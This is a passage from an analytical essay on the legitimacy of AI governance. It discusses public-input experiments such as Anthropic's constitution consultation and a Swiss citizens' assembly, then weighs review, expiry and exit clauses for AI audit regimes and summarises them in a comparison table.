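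The result did not bind Anthropic. The company later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it replaced the 2023 list of principles with the much longer constitution mentioned earlier (Fortune, 2026). Beltoft and colleagues find this troubling because the company now justifies the document with its own ethical arguments and relies less on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

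Citizens' assemblies give people more time. The organisers of the Swiss assembly wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and found 177 people willing and able to attend for four days, about 2.5% of those invited. From these they chose 40 by a lottery weighted to match the population in age, sex, education and politics. In November 2025 the 40 members heard from AI specialists and two members of parliament, argued in small groups, and agreed on the wording of 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards.

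The members were pleased with the process. In an exit survey of 39 of them, the final report scored an average of 10.4 out of 11. They also thought more favourably of AI than before. These results are hard to interpret because the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, helped pay for it and provided its main expert. Members rated the organisers as very neutral, but people who hear about a subject mostly from one source can't easily judge that source's neutrality. The survey also doesn't show whether the millions of people who weren't there would trust the proposals, which the report describes only as a "working basis" for further discussion.

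Newer efforts have no more power. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, after a three-month process in which AI was one of several topics. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly. An Irish parliamentary committee has also asked for one. In June, its vice chair was still urging the government to set it up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

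### Approval without control

A company that commissions a public panel might gain the public's approval without giving up any control. Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, raises this worry in a talk summarised in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. AI companies that consult the public still choose the questions and can ignore the answers. Their methods also fall short of normal democratic practice, for instance when they exclude people who know little about AI. A company could ask a panel how politely its chatbot should refuse a request, but not whether to release the model, and then advertise that the public helped write the rules.

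Some arguments for public input make the worry more plausible. Rose, who works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, argues that public input would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". It may, and people may be right to feel less anxious if a company changes course as a result. But a company that mainly wants those effects could get them from a panel it ignores. Anthropic says its method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The accountability claim is the weakest, because participants could do nothing if the company set their rules aside.

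Chwalisz's own reply is that these experiments are useful building blocks, as long as nobody mistakes them for a complete system. Beltoft and colleagues similarly think it can be legitimate to ask for advice without promising to follow it, provided the organisers are clear about what they are offering. This seems right, since the people who picked rules for "our AI Chatbot" might reasonably have assumed the rules would govern a product, when they were mainly used in a small test model.

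Taking the company out of the process doesn't solve the problem either. No AI company commissioned the Swiss assembly, yet the assembly's proposals bind nobody. But 40 people chosen by lot have a weak claim to make law for a whole country. A reasonable compromise is to require the government or company to adopt each proposal or explain publicly why it won't, and to leave binding decisions to an elected body or a referendum. People who defer to the assembly would then at least know what happened to its advice.

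### Review, expiry and exit

The parties to any regime will learn things that change their minds. A scheduled review lets them discuss what they have learned while the regime stays in force. An expiry date ends the regime unless they renew it, and an exit right lets one party leave while the others continue. All three help parties whose reasons were mistaken, but they also make the regime harder to rely on. Beltoft and colleagues note that a constitution that changes too easily stops being a constraint.

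The timing of an expiry date can matter as much as its existence. In the earlier example, the audit law harmed both sides on average, but the developer supported it for about seven years and the safety group for about twenty. If the law expired after five years, both would mistakenly support renewing it. If it expired after ten, the developer would want to let it lapse and the group would still want to renew it. The expiry date would then help the developer, which would only have to block the renewal instead of persuading the legislature to repeal the law.

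The American law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, shows both the benefit and the risk of giving an oversight regime an expiry date. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, with a five-year limit, and renewed it twice. Many Republicans turned against it during the investigation of the Iran-Contra affair under President Reagan, and it lapsed in 1992. Congress revived it in 1994, but Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton turned many Democrats against it too, and it lapsed for good in 1999. The expiry date let Congress drop a law that both parties had come to dislike. It also made the prosecutors' powers depend on politicians whose colleagues they might investigate. An AI auditor facing renewal could become reluctant to halt the models of a company with friends in the legislature.

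Exit rights weaken assurance the most. Suppose a developer has to spend 3 units on a secure site where auditors can test its models, and gains 1 unit for each year that its main rival stays in the scheme, counting the year the rival leaves. If there is a 10% chance each year that the rival will leave, the developer can expect 1/0.1 = 10 years of benefit and should build the site. If the chance is 40%, it can expect only 2.5 years and should not. The developer has to guess this chance, even if the rival has no intention of leaving.

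Parties are also most tempted to leave a regime when oversight matters most. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. A developer could likewise leave an audit scheme on the day it expected a halt. The scheme could prevent this by requiring a year's notice and keeping existing halts in force after the developer leaves.

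If a company could easily leave a regime but stays, that is some evidence that it wants the regime. Review alone doesn't provide this evidence, because a company that cannot leave may only be complying. A right to exit therefore suits a voluntary scheme like the White House Accord better than a law meant to protect people from the companies most likely to leave. For the audit law, a fixed review with no automatic expiry seems better. The safety group could then rely on the auditor still being there next year, and the developer would know when it could next argue for a change. The review would work best if the parties had recorded their forecasts and could compare them with audit results and incident reports.

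The table sets each condition against the four shortfalls, with the evidence for it.

| Condition | Incomplete reasons | Divergent reasons | Mistaken reasons | Deferred reasons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from recognised bodies | Little help | Helps if the parties recognise the same body | Little help | Helps | Surveys of trust, and one study of legal form in China |
| Rules and reasons in familiar forms | Helps if people can use them | Little help | Helps if people trust the source | Some help | Mixed experiments on explanations |
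| A real chance to contest | Little help | Gives the losing side a hearing | Corrects individual decisions | Helps | Tyler's interviews and mixed trials, none on AI |
| Recorded minority positions | Little help | Helps with values | Excludes factual disputes | Little help | A simulation that didn't measure acceptance |
| Citizens' assemblies | Help those who attend | Some help | Help if the experts are balanced | Help if outsiders trust them | An exit survey of 39 people |
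| Independent audits | Little help | Little help | Help with beliefs about models | Help | Small exercises with planted faults |
| Scheduled review | Little help | Some help | Helps if the parties recorded their forecasts | Little help | No direct test on AI oversight |
| Expiry dates and exit rights | Little help | Let a dissatisfied party stop or leave | Help, but weaken assurance | Little help | Historical cases only |
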